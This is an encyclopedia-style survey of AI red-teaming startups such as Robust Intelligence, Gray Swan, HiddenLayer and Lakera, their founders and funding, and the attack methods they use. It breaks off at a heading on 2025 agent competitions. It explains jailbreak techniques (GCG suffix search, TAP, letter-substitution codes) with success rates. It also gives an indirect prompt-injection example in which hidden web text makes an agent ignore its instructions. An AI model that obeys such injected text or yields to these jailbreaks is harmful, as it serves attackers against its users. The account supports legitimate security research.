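# AI red-teaming and AI security startups founded by adversarial machine learning researchers

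## Attack research on AI and where it is done

AI red-teaming and AI security startups attack AI systems for paying customers, sell software to defend those systems, or do both. They began to appear around 2019, and the best known include Robust Intelligence, Lakera, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Haize Labs. Many of their founders came from adversarial machine learning, the study of how machine learning systems fail under deliberate attack. Researchers in that field can work at these startups, at universities, or at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

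Much of the business is red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. Security engineers first used the term for a group with permission to imitate an attack on an organisation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers broadened it to cover a wider set of flaws. The firm best placed to attack a model is often one that the model's developer has given access, and perhaps paid. It is therefore an open question whether startups preserve an ability to attack AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, or make that ability dependent on contracts and owners.

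### From misread pictures to hijacked agents

The field's early targets were small models that each did one task. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to spam filters in 2004 and the image classifiers of the 2010s, which assign a label to a picture. The standard attack on a classifier is an adversarial example. Given a photograph x of a cat, with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the pixels that makes the classifier f mislabel the picture, f(x + δ) ≠ y, while changing no pixel by more than a fixed limit, such as 8/255 of the full brightness range. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute how the model's error changes with each pixel, shift the pixels in the direction that raises the error, and repeat. The altered picture still looks like a cat to a person, but the classifier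 labels it "guacamole".

That problem is precisely defined. The attacker's limit is a number, and the defender's score is the share of altered pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Even so, the problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work, and many of the published defences were not rigorously tested.

Attacks on large language models are harder to define clearly than attacks on classifiers, because these models produce free text instead of a label. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot trained never to swear may do so when a user asks it to write a scene in which a sailor drops an anchor on his foot. This kind of role play also works for serious requests. No limit like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes applies, because the developer wants the model to refuse however the request is written.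 Researchers also have no formal test for "harmful", so they usually have a second language model judge the answers, and that judge can be wrong. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer contains nothing harmful.

Once developers began to connect models to web pages, mailboxes and other tools, the attacker no longer had to be the user. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads during a task, meant to make the agent serve the attacker. For example, someone might ask an agent to summarise a bread recipe on a page where the author has hidden a line in white text on a white background. The line tells any AI reading it to ignore its earlier instructions and call the bread the best in the county, and the agent adds that claim to its summary. A similar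 instruction hidden in an invoice could direct the agent to make a payment. Success is easier to judge than with jailbreaks, since the agent either sent the money or did not, but a fair test needs a realistic agent with working tools, which is expensive to build.

Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, and the figure means little until one knows what was counted. If an attack works in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Counted per attempt, the system looks sturdy. Counted per attack goal, with 100 tries at each, it looks broken. The kind of attack matters as much. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by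 Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks got past most existing guardrails. (A guardrail is a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what it judges harmful.)

That paper also describes a steady move from handmade attacks to automated search. A year earlier, Rando and colleagues thought that human experts still produced the strongest attacks on language models. To the extent that this is still true, the ability to attack models belongs to particular people, who take it with them when they change jobs.

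### Three employers

Universities let researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers, but usually cannot give them enough computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, in which the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for days at a time. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) documents a decline in purely academic teams working on the topics that need the most computing, and a shift among academics towards open models already trained by industry. The Center for AI Safety gives AI safety researchers free use of its *Compute Cluster*, a pool of 80 high-end GPUs, and many of them could not otherwise afford to work with large models. Attack researchers can partly work around the shortage because they need a trained model to attack, not the budget to train one. But breaking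 an open model does not show that the same attack works on a closed commercial one.

Closed models are harder for researchers to access. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. This gave researchers a reason to pick milder attacks than the ones they thought important. People who knew someone inside a company also seemed to get into its access programme more easily. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws in companies' systems, launched a voluntary version on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith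 AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Firms that adopt its framework agree not to take legal action over authorised research.

The frontier labs have kept tighter control over attack research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI vets the members of its red-team network and commissions their work at its discretion, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them to give notice first and coordinate the timing.

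By contrast, an attack researcher inside a lab can work on a model before release, with access to its internals and enough computing power, and can see the fix made. But the lab decides what gets published. Carlini (2025), a prominent attack researcher and one of Rando's co-authors, wrote *Career Update* on leaving Google DeepMind after seven years at Google. He said that approval for papers had become considerably harder to get, and that he had managed to publish only through a "willingness to just force my way through". A month later, according to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

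Carlini next went to Anthropic, mainly because he wanted to influence frontier models before their deployment. He said he had also received assurances about his research that others might not get. The other two options he listed were a faculty post and a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders. He did not list a startup. According to Zeki, a company that tracks such moves, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures cover every speciality, so they are only weak evidence that attack researchers favour large AI companies over startups.

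A startup has customers and investors, but no tenured posts or frontier models of its own. Customers bring revenue, and some hire the startup to attack systems they own, which gives it access that no terms of service would allow. Investors pay for staff and computing before the revenue comes. Founders can also attack public systems on their own initiative and publish the results, which is good advertising. However, commercial testing is usually confidential, and investors want a product that sells to many buyers and eventually a sale or public listing of the company. A firm can still speak freely under these conditions, but unlike a professor, whose freedom to do so comes with the job, it depends on terms that vary from one contract to the next.

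### What independence would require

Independent attack capacity is the ability of people outside a model's developer to choose a target, get access to it, break it and publish what they found. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test, which applies to AI evaluation in general. The test is whether the evaluator can, without anyone else's approval, choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going. The last condition matters because a firm may meet every condition for this year's model and lose one of them for the next.

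Kenya's AI Safety Institute is an example of partial capacity. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, it built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any model. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, people who designed a test without controlling its computing, funding and model access had partial independence at most.

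Testers cannot freely choose what to attack when someone else sets the scope. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Even without a veto, a tester whose scope is set by the developer may have excellent access and never examine the feature that worries outsiders most.

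*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens everything and lets the tester retrain the model. Testers with only the public product face guardrails that hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits that may leave too few results for statistics. Time also limits testing. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

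Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that employees of the two companies fear that models their companies have not released are too unsafe to release. Outsiders can attack such models only by invitation, and they cannot count on being invited. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two labs' new models. By 1 December, the institute had nonetheless published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

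Breaking an AI system takes skill. An unskilled team with full access and freedom to publish will honestly report that it found nothing, and readers will take the system to be safe. Such a report is also hard to check later. Developers update closed models without notice, as Rando and colleagues complain, so a second team may be attacking a different system under the same name.

In the autumn of 2026 there was an open dispute over what outside evaluators could publish. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this out of concern for trade secrets. Both companies gave milder accounts, which are summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right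 to sign off reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it removes secret details and does not seek to approve whole reports. The concern has some basis, as Charnock and colleagues note that a leak of bypass methods could help real attackers and that word probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and architecture.

An invented case shows how a firm could meet three of the conditions but fail the one on publication. Four researchers leave a university and found a company called Plover. They choose their own target, an email assistant that a frontier lab is about to release, and offer to test it. The lab gives them five weeks and agrees to turn off the guardrails whenever they ask. Plover sets 50 attack goals, such as making the assistant forward a message to a stranger, and achieves 31 of them by hiding text in calendar invitations.

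The contract allows publication only with the lab's written consent. The lab fixes the flaws behind 20 of the 31, asks for more time on the other 11, and releases the assistant on schedule. Its system card, the developer's report on how the model was tested, mentions that an outside firm tested the product and that the lab acted on the findings. The lab keeps extending the delay on the remaining 11. Nobody has lied, and the assistant is safer than it would have been, but a hospital considering buying it learns nothing about the 11 and cannot tell whether Plover tested it thoroughly or gave up after an afternoon. Plover could instead have bought an ordinary subscription and kept the right to publish, but it would then have faced the guardrails, query limits and terms of service, and might have reached only six goals.

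### Lab customers and enterprise customers

Plover's customer was also its target, but most businesses that use AI are not in that position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates frontier companies, which build and train general-purpose AI, from enterprise companies, which deploy tools that others built.

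A lab that pays for a test wants to know how its model behaves, whoever uses it. It can retrain the model in response to the results, and may report them in a system card. There are few such buyers, and each controls access to its own models. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that frontier companies largely dictate what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

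A bank might build a customer-service assistant on a lab's model, adding its own instructions and documents, a connection to account records and perhaps a third company's guardrail. The bank wants to know whether a customer can prompt the assistant to reveal someone else's balance. If so, it can narrow the assistant's permissions, rewrite the instructions or buy a better guardrail. It usually cannot change the model, and it rarely has the developer's inside information about it. Many enterprise buyers also want products that involve no attack, such as model scanners, which check stored model files for malicious code or tampering before anyone loads them.

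Results from one kind of test do not carry over to the other. Kalkar and colleagues recommend tying each finding to a particular version in a particular use. In their example, one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need independent verification. If a test finds no problems with the bank's assistant, that is weak evidence that the same model is safe in a clinic. Testing the model alone does not show whether the bank gave its assistant too many permissions.

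A bank that hires a security firm to test its AI assistant has little reason to protect the reputation of the lab that made the underlying model, and a firm with hundreds of such customers can risk annoying a lab. But the bank has every reason to keep quiet about flaws in its own assistant, and a flaw in one bank's permissions makes a poor research paper anyway. A firm that lives on enterprise contracts may therefore be independent of the labs and still spend very little time attacking the models all its customers depend on.

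## Who founded the firms

A startup's ability to attack the models its customers use depends on its people, starting with the founders. Some founders had published attacks on machine learning systems for years. Others encountered adversarial machine learning at work, while hunting malware, working on AI for aircraft or managing machine learning products. The table lists six firms in order of founding. In it, "attack research" means published work in adversarial machine learning.

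| Firm | Founders | Earlier work | Founded | First product | Money raised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Yaron Singer, Kojin Oshiba | Attack research at Harvard | 2019 | AI firewall | $44 million by 2021 | Cisco bought it in 2024 |
| Lakera | David Haber, Matthias Kraft, Mateo Rojas-Carulla | AI for aircraft; machine learning research | 2021 | Testing software for image-recognition models | $30 million by 2024 | Check Point bought it in 2025 |
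| HiddenLayer | Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns, Jim Ballard | Malware research and data science at Cylance | 2022 | Software that detects attacks on models | Over $155 million | Independent |
| Protect AI | Ian Swanson, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, Badar Ahmed | Machine learning products at large technology companies | 2022 | Scanner for data scientists' notebooks | $108.5 million by 2024 | Palo Alto Networks bought it in 2025 |
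| Gray Swan | Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter | Attack research at Carnegie Mellon | Public launch in 2024 | Automated attack tool; hardened language model | $40 million in 2026, plus an earlier round | Independent |
| Haize Labs | Leonard Tang, Steve Li | Student research at Harvard (Tang) | 2024 | Red teaming | Not public | Beacon Software bought it in 2026 |

### Robust Intelligence

In January 2019 Yaron Singer was an associate professor of computer science at Harvard, and Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019) described his work on making AI systems harder to fool. One idea was to use several classifiers instead of one, since more than one boundary can separate two kinds of picture. By June he and Juan Perdomo had studied how to attack this defence in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), which considers a defender who picks a classifier at random each time.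 The attacker looks for noise that lowers the accuracy of whichever classifier resists it best. Singer and Perdomo showed that finding the best such attack is equivalent to solving a zero-sum game in which the attacker must also randomise.

That is attack research, but the company grew out of a broader worry. Warner, in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, traces it to Singer's years as a graduate student at Berkeley, when he ran a startup that calculated what to pay people for posting advertisements on social media. The system kept giving wrong answers. Singer decided the problem was that a model's predictions were passed to a program that treated them as true. His example is a route planner, which predicts how long each street will take and then computes the fastest route as if the predictions were facts. An error in the predictions spoils the route, whether it is accidental or deliberately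 planted.

Warner's account, published by the company's first investor, Sequoia Capital, presents the founders' foresight favorably but also describes how slowly the business began. In late 2019 Singer put together a trial for JPMorgan Chase that exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models, but the bank turned him down after one of its engineers concluded that it didn't need such a product. The startup made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, using mock-up screens for software that did not yet exist. Expedia's head of data science wanted the software for quality control, perhaps more than for security, because his researchers had doctorates but little coding experience. The startup was led by an attack researcher, yet it earned its first revenue largely by checking for ordinary mistakes. Three months before delivery, seven of its twelve employees quit.

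As a Harvard undergraduate, Kojin Oshiba had special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar, and the two wrote papers together before they founded the company. Seedtable's startup directory entry, *Yaron Singer*, also lists Alexander Rilee and Eric Balkanski as founders, but the better sources, Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* and Warner, name only Singer and Oshiba.

The founders' expertise also became outdated quickly. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was newly popular, customers stopped spending on protection for predictive models. Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a prototype for language models in six weeks. Within six months the whole company was working on it.

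### Gray Swan

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter fit the description at least as well as Singer. Both are professors at Carnegie Mellon University, where they had studied attacks on deep learning for over a decade. In 2023, with doctoral student Andy Zou and former student Zifan Wang, they published a string of text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a chatbot far more likely to answer it, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*.

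Gray Swan launched publicly a year later, on 16 July 2024, with two products (Gray Swan, 2024). Shade attacks a customer's AI system automatically and keeps doing so as the system changes. Cygnet was a version of Meta's Llama-3 that the team had trained to resist attack, and anyone could try it for free. Both came out of the founders' own research, which was much closer to a finished product than it had been for Singer and Oshiba.

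The same announcement listed the leadership as two Carnegie Mellon faculty members and two founders of the Center for AI Safety. Who counted as a founder soon became a political matter because Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was closely associated with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Pirate Wires called him a co-founder of Gray Swan and raised a possible conflict of interest. According to Fortune (2024), critics thought the bill would require companies to use the kind of auditing tools that Gray Swan made.

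On 25 July, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) called Hendrycks an adviser, took no position on the bill and said that it would never be a compliance auditor. Hendrycks gave up his entire stake and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. California's governor vetoed the bill that September, so it never became clear whether the law would have brought the company business. The episode shows how quickly people can use a researcher's shares to argue against the researcher's public views, even when the researcher held those views before owning the shares.

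Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* now lists only Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders, with Fredrikson as chief executive and Kolter as chief scientist. On his own website, Kolter describes himself as the company's chief technical adviser, which sounds like a smaller role. He also heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, holds a post at the German engineering company Bosch, and sits on the board of OpenAI, where he chairs the safety and security committee.

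On 28 May 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million round for Gray Swan, led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. The other investors included the data company Snowflake, which also builds Gray Swan's guardrail into its platform. By then Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, including frontier labs and large companies.

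### HiddenLayer and the Cylance bypass

HiddenLayer's founders came to the field as defenders. By the company's account, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and Jim Ballard were working at Cylance, which used deep learning to detect malware, when attackers got past its model for Windows programs in 2019. The attackers had studied the model's responses until they could produce files that it would let through. The three led Cylance's response, and then decided that every company using machine learning would eventually have the same problem.

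Independent evidence confirms that the attack took place. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber beat Cylance's detector that July. The detector was a neural network that classified programs as malicious or harmless. It relied too heavily on certain details, including a particular set of text strings, to decide that a file was safe. The researchers found out which strings mattered and added them to the end of known malware, without needing to rewrite it.

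The trick worked on about 85% of the malicious files the researchers tested, while Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon, thought the difference hardly mattered, since an unskilled attacker could use the trick either way. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with and strengthened the model. CERT still expected attackers to have plenty of ways to exploit the remaining features, because other neural networks with a similar structure had been easy to deceive.

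This is very probably the event in HiddenLayer's story, since the year, product and method all match, though neither account mentions the other. If so, the "attackers" were security researchers. They chose a product, worked out how it made its decisions, defeated it and published their findings. Cylance learned of the flaw on the day of publication, 18 July, and released a fix by 21 July. HiddenLayer writes that the attack made it possible to infect every Cylance customer, but the CERT note records no infections. The founders of HiddenLayer, one of the best-funded AI security firms, thus seem to have learned the value of this work from outside researchers who tested the product without asking permission.

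The founders' part in the response is known only from their own accounts, and the details vary a little. SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform* mentions a Cylance background only for Sestito and Burns. Sestito, who began as a malware analyst at a food distributor, told the podcast Sales Bluebird that all three had worked together at Cylance and then at two other security companies, Agari and Qualys. These accounts describe direct experience of defending a model that someone had just broken, rather than academic attack research.

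They founded HiddenLayer in March 2022 with $6 million. Its first product monitored the inputs and outputs of a customer's model for signs that somebody was probing it, and a model scanner followed. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a further $50 million in funding. On 2 September 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced another $100 million from a group led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital, after a year in which its recurring revenue grew more than tenfold. That brings its total funding to over $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

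### Lakera, Haize Labs and Protect AI

Lakera's founders came mostly from industrial machine learning. David Haber and Matthias Kraft had worked at Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI to help fly aircraft, where the hard part is persuading a regulator that a neural network is safe enough to rely on. Mateo Rojas-Carulla had a doctorate in machine learning and had published on how to build models that keep working when the data change. That field is closely related to adversarial machine learning, but it deals with natural changes in data rather than deliberate attacks. Lakera's first product, which tested image-recognition models for weaknesses, fitted this background. The company became known for its work on attacks only in 2023, when it turned to language models.

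Haize Labs is harder to classify. Leonard Tang started it in 2024, and Dina (2026), in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*, names Steve Li as a co-founder. As a Harvard student, Tang co-wrote a paper on how outsiders can tell whether a company has hidden a watermark in its language model's output. Studying a closed model's behavior from the outside is useful training for an attacker. But Tang had a shorter research record than Kolter or Singer, and he did most of the attack research he is known for at Haize Labs. He is one of a younger group whose first serious research job was at a startup.

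Protect AI's founders, by contrast, had no background in attack research. Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023) names them as Ian Swanson, Daryan Dehghanpisheh and Badar Ahmed. Swanson and Dehghanpisheh had worked on machine learning at Amazon's cloud business, and they knew that companies built models from downloaded files, open-source packages and notebooks full of code that no security team had read. They built software to check those parts. It could give a buyer a good deal of protection without anyone trying to jailbreak a model.

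The two best-funded firms in the table, HiddenLayer and Protect AI, have no academic attack researcher among their founders. Investors have evidently put more money into founders who understand what a company's security department buys than into founders who have published attacks, though six firms are too few to prove a rule, and some had more years to raise money than others.

### Firms that professors started

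Several smaller firms match the description better than most of those in the table. Researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy, including Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, started the oldest of these, Pluribus One, in 2015. Biggio and Roli had helped found the field of adversarial machine learning with early work on how to get malicious files past a trained classifier.

Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zurich and Rando's co-author on the paper about the field's lack of progress, co-founded Invariant Labs, which worked on the security of AI agents. Virtue AI's founders include Bo Li and Dawn Song, who were on a team that made a classifier misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on the sign. Mindgard grew out of Peter Garraghan's group at Lancaster University in England. Garraghan's main subject had been large computer systems, but the group had also studied how an attacker can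 copy a model by querying it.

Adding these four to the table would make the usual description of the industry look much more accurate, but only because they were chosen for fitting it. They do show that a professor can start such a firm without resigning, since Biggio, Tramèr, Song and Garraghan all kept their professorships.

### Why they left, or stayed

Singer started a company as a graduate student to get data. "As an academic, nobody would talk to me, and I needed data," he told Warner. He then returned to academia for about a decade, and Harvard gave him tenure early. After that, he wanted to see his research used. He invited Oshiba to his office and proposed a startup before they had agreed what it would do, and Oshiba accepted before asking for details.

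Tenure was part of the reason Singer left academia, even though it protects a researcher's independence. At least as a student, he had not found a bank or travel company willing to give him access to its systems. Calcalist's *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence* presents his departure as a decision to walk away from a promising career, and he did not return to it. He is now a vice president at Cisco.

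Fredrikson and Kolter give a reason that has more to do with the market. In a June 2026 interview with Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Kolter argued that AI systems can be tricked in ways that ordinary software cannot, and that nearly everyone relies on the same few models, so one good attack on a popular coding agent works against many users at once. He said the labs do a lot of security work themselves, but separate companies usually emerge to protect a new platform.

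Kolter has a commercial interest in this argument, since he has a security company to sell. The argument is still reasonable, because a hospital and a bank want their agents to obey different rules, and a general-purpose model cannot come with all of them built in. It is a weaker argument for hiring outside attackers, since a lab has every reason to find the security flaws in its own coding agent and could employ people who are good at it. Kolter's better point may be that the problem remains unsolved, so a company selling protection still has to do research, which would also explain why neither man has left Carnegie Mellon.

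Sestito became a founder because he had watched a model fail and could find nobody selling a remedy. He told Sales Bluebird that researchers had been publishing on attacks on models since 2013 and that data scientists understood them well, but that most of the security chiefs who held the budgets did not. Closing that gap became a job in itself. Sestito joked that he worked at a sales and marketing company while Burns and Ballard, his colleagues at the same firm, worked at an adversarial machine learning company.

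A founder who is good at attacking models, or at stopping attacks, may spend the next five years talking to customers. Fredrikson runs Gray Swan while holding a professorship, and Kolter manages a university department. It is unclear how much time either has left to break models himself. Their doctoral students and employees probably matter more to that work by now.

### How many fit the description

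Established attack researchers founded two of the six firms in the table, Robust Intelligence and Gray Swan. Haize Labs is a borderline case. Lakera's founders came from industrial machine learning, HiddenLayer's from security practice, and Protect AI's from building machine learning products.

Only three of the 15 founders in the table were professors when they started their firms, and most of the others had no university post to give up. Singer left, and Fredrikson and Kolter are the only founders who have kept a university post.

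## How the firms find attacks

Founders who run a company have little time to break models themselves, so the firms get attacks from software that searches for inputs a model will mishandle and from crowds who compete to break models. People at the firms, or people who later founded them, published much of the work on automated search as research.

### Searching with a model's own gradients

Fredrikson, Kolter and their students used a search to find the string of text they published in 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) named the search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The string is a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates, and it usually looks like gibberish to a person.

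The search needs a goal that a computer can score. Demanding one exact harmful answer would be too narrow, since many different answers would do. Zou and colleagues aimed only for the start of the reply, an agreeable opening that repeats the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and t₁…t_H for the tokens of the opening. The model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, so the probability of the whole opening is a product, and the attacker looks for the suffix that minimises its negative logarithm:

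L(s) = −log p(t₁…t_H | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

The loss L is zero when the model is certain to open that way, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely.

An attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount, but can only replace a token with a different one. Testing every possible swap at all 20 positions would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do, but only as a rough guide. It lists the 256 most promising swaps for each position, picks 512 at random from all the lists together, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, and keeps the best one. It does this 500 times. An older method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but chose one position in advance at each step and tried swaps only there. Against Vicuna, a small open model, GCG produced the exact harmful string it was targeting in 88% of cases, compared with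 25% for AutoPrompt.

All of this requires the model's parameters, which developers of closed models don't release. Zou and colleagues instead built attacks on open models and transferred them to commercial chatbots. They added up the losses over 25 requests and several open models to find suffixes that would work across all of them. Over 388 new requests, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6%, PaLM-2 with 66%, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%. A request counted as a success if any one of several suffixes worked. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, resembled them after learning from ChatGPT's answers.

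After a certain number of steps, the suffix kept improving against the open models but transferred less and less well to the closed ones. Some requests failed on GPT-3.5 with every suffix, so one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one by hand, and nearly all of them then worked.

For people outside the labs, transfer mattered more than any of the percentages. It meant that a university team could develop an attack on a closed model using open ones, and needed the closed model only for the final check. (The team was not wholly outside the labs, since Carlini and a second co-author, Milad Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind.)

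### Models that attack other models

Robust Intelligence and researchers from Yale developed a different method, which needs no access to the target model's parameters. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which Singer co-authored, uses three language models: an attacker that writes prompts, an evaluator that judges them, and the target.

The method, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), starts from a request that the target refuses. The attacker model can see its earlier attempts and writes several variations. The evaluator discards those that look unlikely to work, mainly because they have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer out of ten. The search ends if an answer scores ten. Otherwise, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and the attacker writes new variations of each.

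*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) restates this loop as a beam search. Each round keeps at most W prompts and generates b variations of each, so the next round has at most W × b candidates. With W = 5 and b = 3, the limit is 15 candidates per round, however long the search runs. Without pruning, generating three variations of every prompt would give 243 candidates by the fifth round.

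Mehrotra and colleagues tested branching and pruning separately. When the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% of requests to 48%. With branching but no pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the search sent the target nearly twice as many queries. The full method succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. The prompts also read like ordinary language, so a filter that looks for gibberish, which might catch a GCG suffix, would miss them.

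*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024), from Haize Labs, describes a simpler method. A program invents a random code that replaces letters with other letters or with numbers, teaches it to the target through worked examples, and sends the harmful request in code. The target answers in code, and the program translates the answer back. If one code fails, the program can keep drawing new ones indefinitely. The code's difficulty has to suit the target, because a code that is too simple weakens the attack and one that is too hard makes a weak model produce nonsense. Huang and colleagues found that stronger models were more vulnerable because they could learn harder codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most capable models on sale, gave harmful answers to 86.3% of 320 requests within 20 tries each.

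Haize Labs built its business on automated search for attacks. Its *How does automated red teaming work?* describes in-house algorithms that search a model's possible inputs for those that cause a particular behaviour. On its blog, the company also introduced Cascade, a method that attacks over several turns of conversation.

### What became of the early success rates

The success rates from 2023 are out of date. Huang and colleagues reran the older methods on five models from 2024, using the same 320 requests. Depending on the model, transferred GCG suffixes worked on between 0.3% and 13.1% of the requests, and TAP worked on between 10.3% and 34.4%. TAP had succeeded on 94% of requests against an early release of GPT-4o, but on only about a third against a version from August 2024 that had received more safety training.

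Better training explains only part of the drop. Huang and colleagues had people check every answer that a judge model marked as harmful, and threw out answers that were vague or factually wrong, which the earlier studies may have counted. They were also comparing rival methods with their own, and a different team might have tuned GCG and TAP more carefully.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results. For three frontier models the company reported on in mid-November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt at getting help with chemical or biological weapons succeeded between 1.4% and 6.2% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 rates, for which a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes, or any of dozens of queries, succeeded.

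The fall in transfer makes closed models harder for independent researchers to test. If a suffix built on open models rarely works on a closed one, an outsider has to search against the closed model directly, as TAP and the Haize Labs method do. This requires sending many harmful requests from an account that the developer can suspend.

*AutoRISE* (2026) classifies searches for attacks by what they vary. GCG varies tokens and TAP varies whole prompts, while *AutoRISE* has an AI agent rewrite the program that carries out the attack strategy. Gray Swan's Shade is another type, in which the attacker is a trained model.

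According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often fail to discover the unnatural strings that gradient methods find. But people thought of spreading an attack over several messages and of putting a request in the past tense, tricks that automated methods did not find by themselves. These tricks worked on many models, which is a good reason for a firm with its own search software to keep paying human testers.

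### Gandalf and the Arena

Lakera crowdsources attacks through Gandalf, a game it put online in 2023. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password, and each level adds a defence. Lakera does not have to judge what counts as harmful, because the player either gets the password or does not. It can also record what people try against each defence, including people who would never apply for a job in security.

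The company later applied the same approach to agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names two benchmarks that used large crowds to test agent security. Lakera's co-founder Rojas-Carulla co-wrote one, b³, with Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and others. The other came out of Gray Swan's Arena.

The Arena is a website where people compete for prize money by breaking AI models whose names they cannot see. It opened in September 2024 with a contest to break chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Fredrikson said that contestants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer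 from Melbourne. By December 2026 the Arena had held 19 challenges covering 147 models, and Gray Swan had paid out more than $1 million in prizes.

### The agent competitions of 2025

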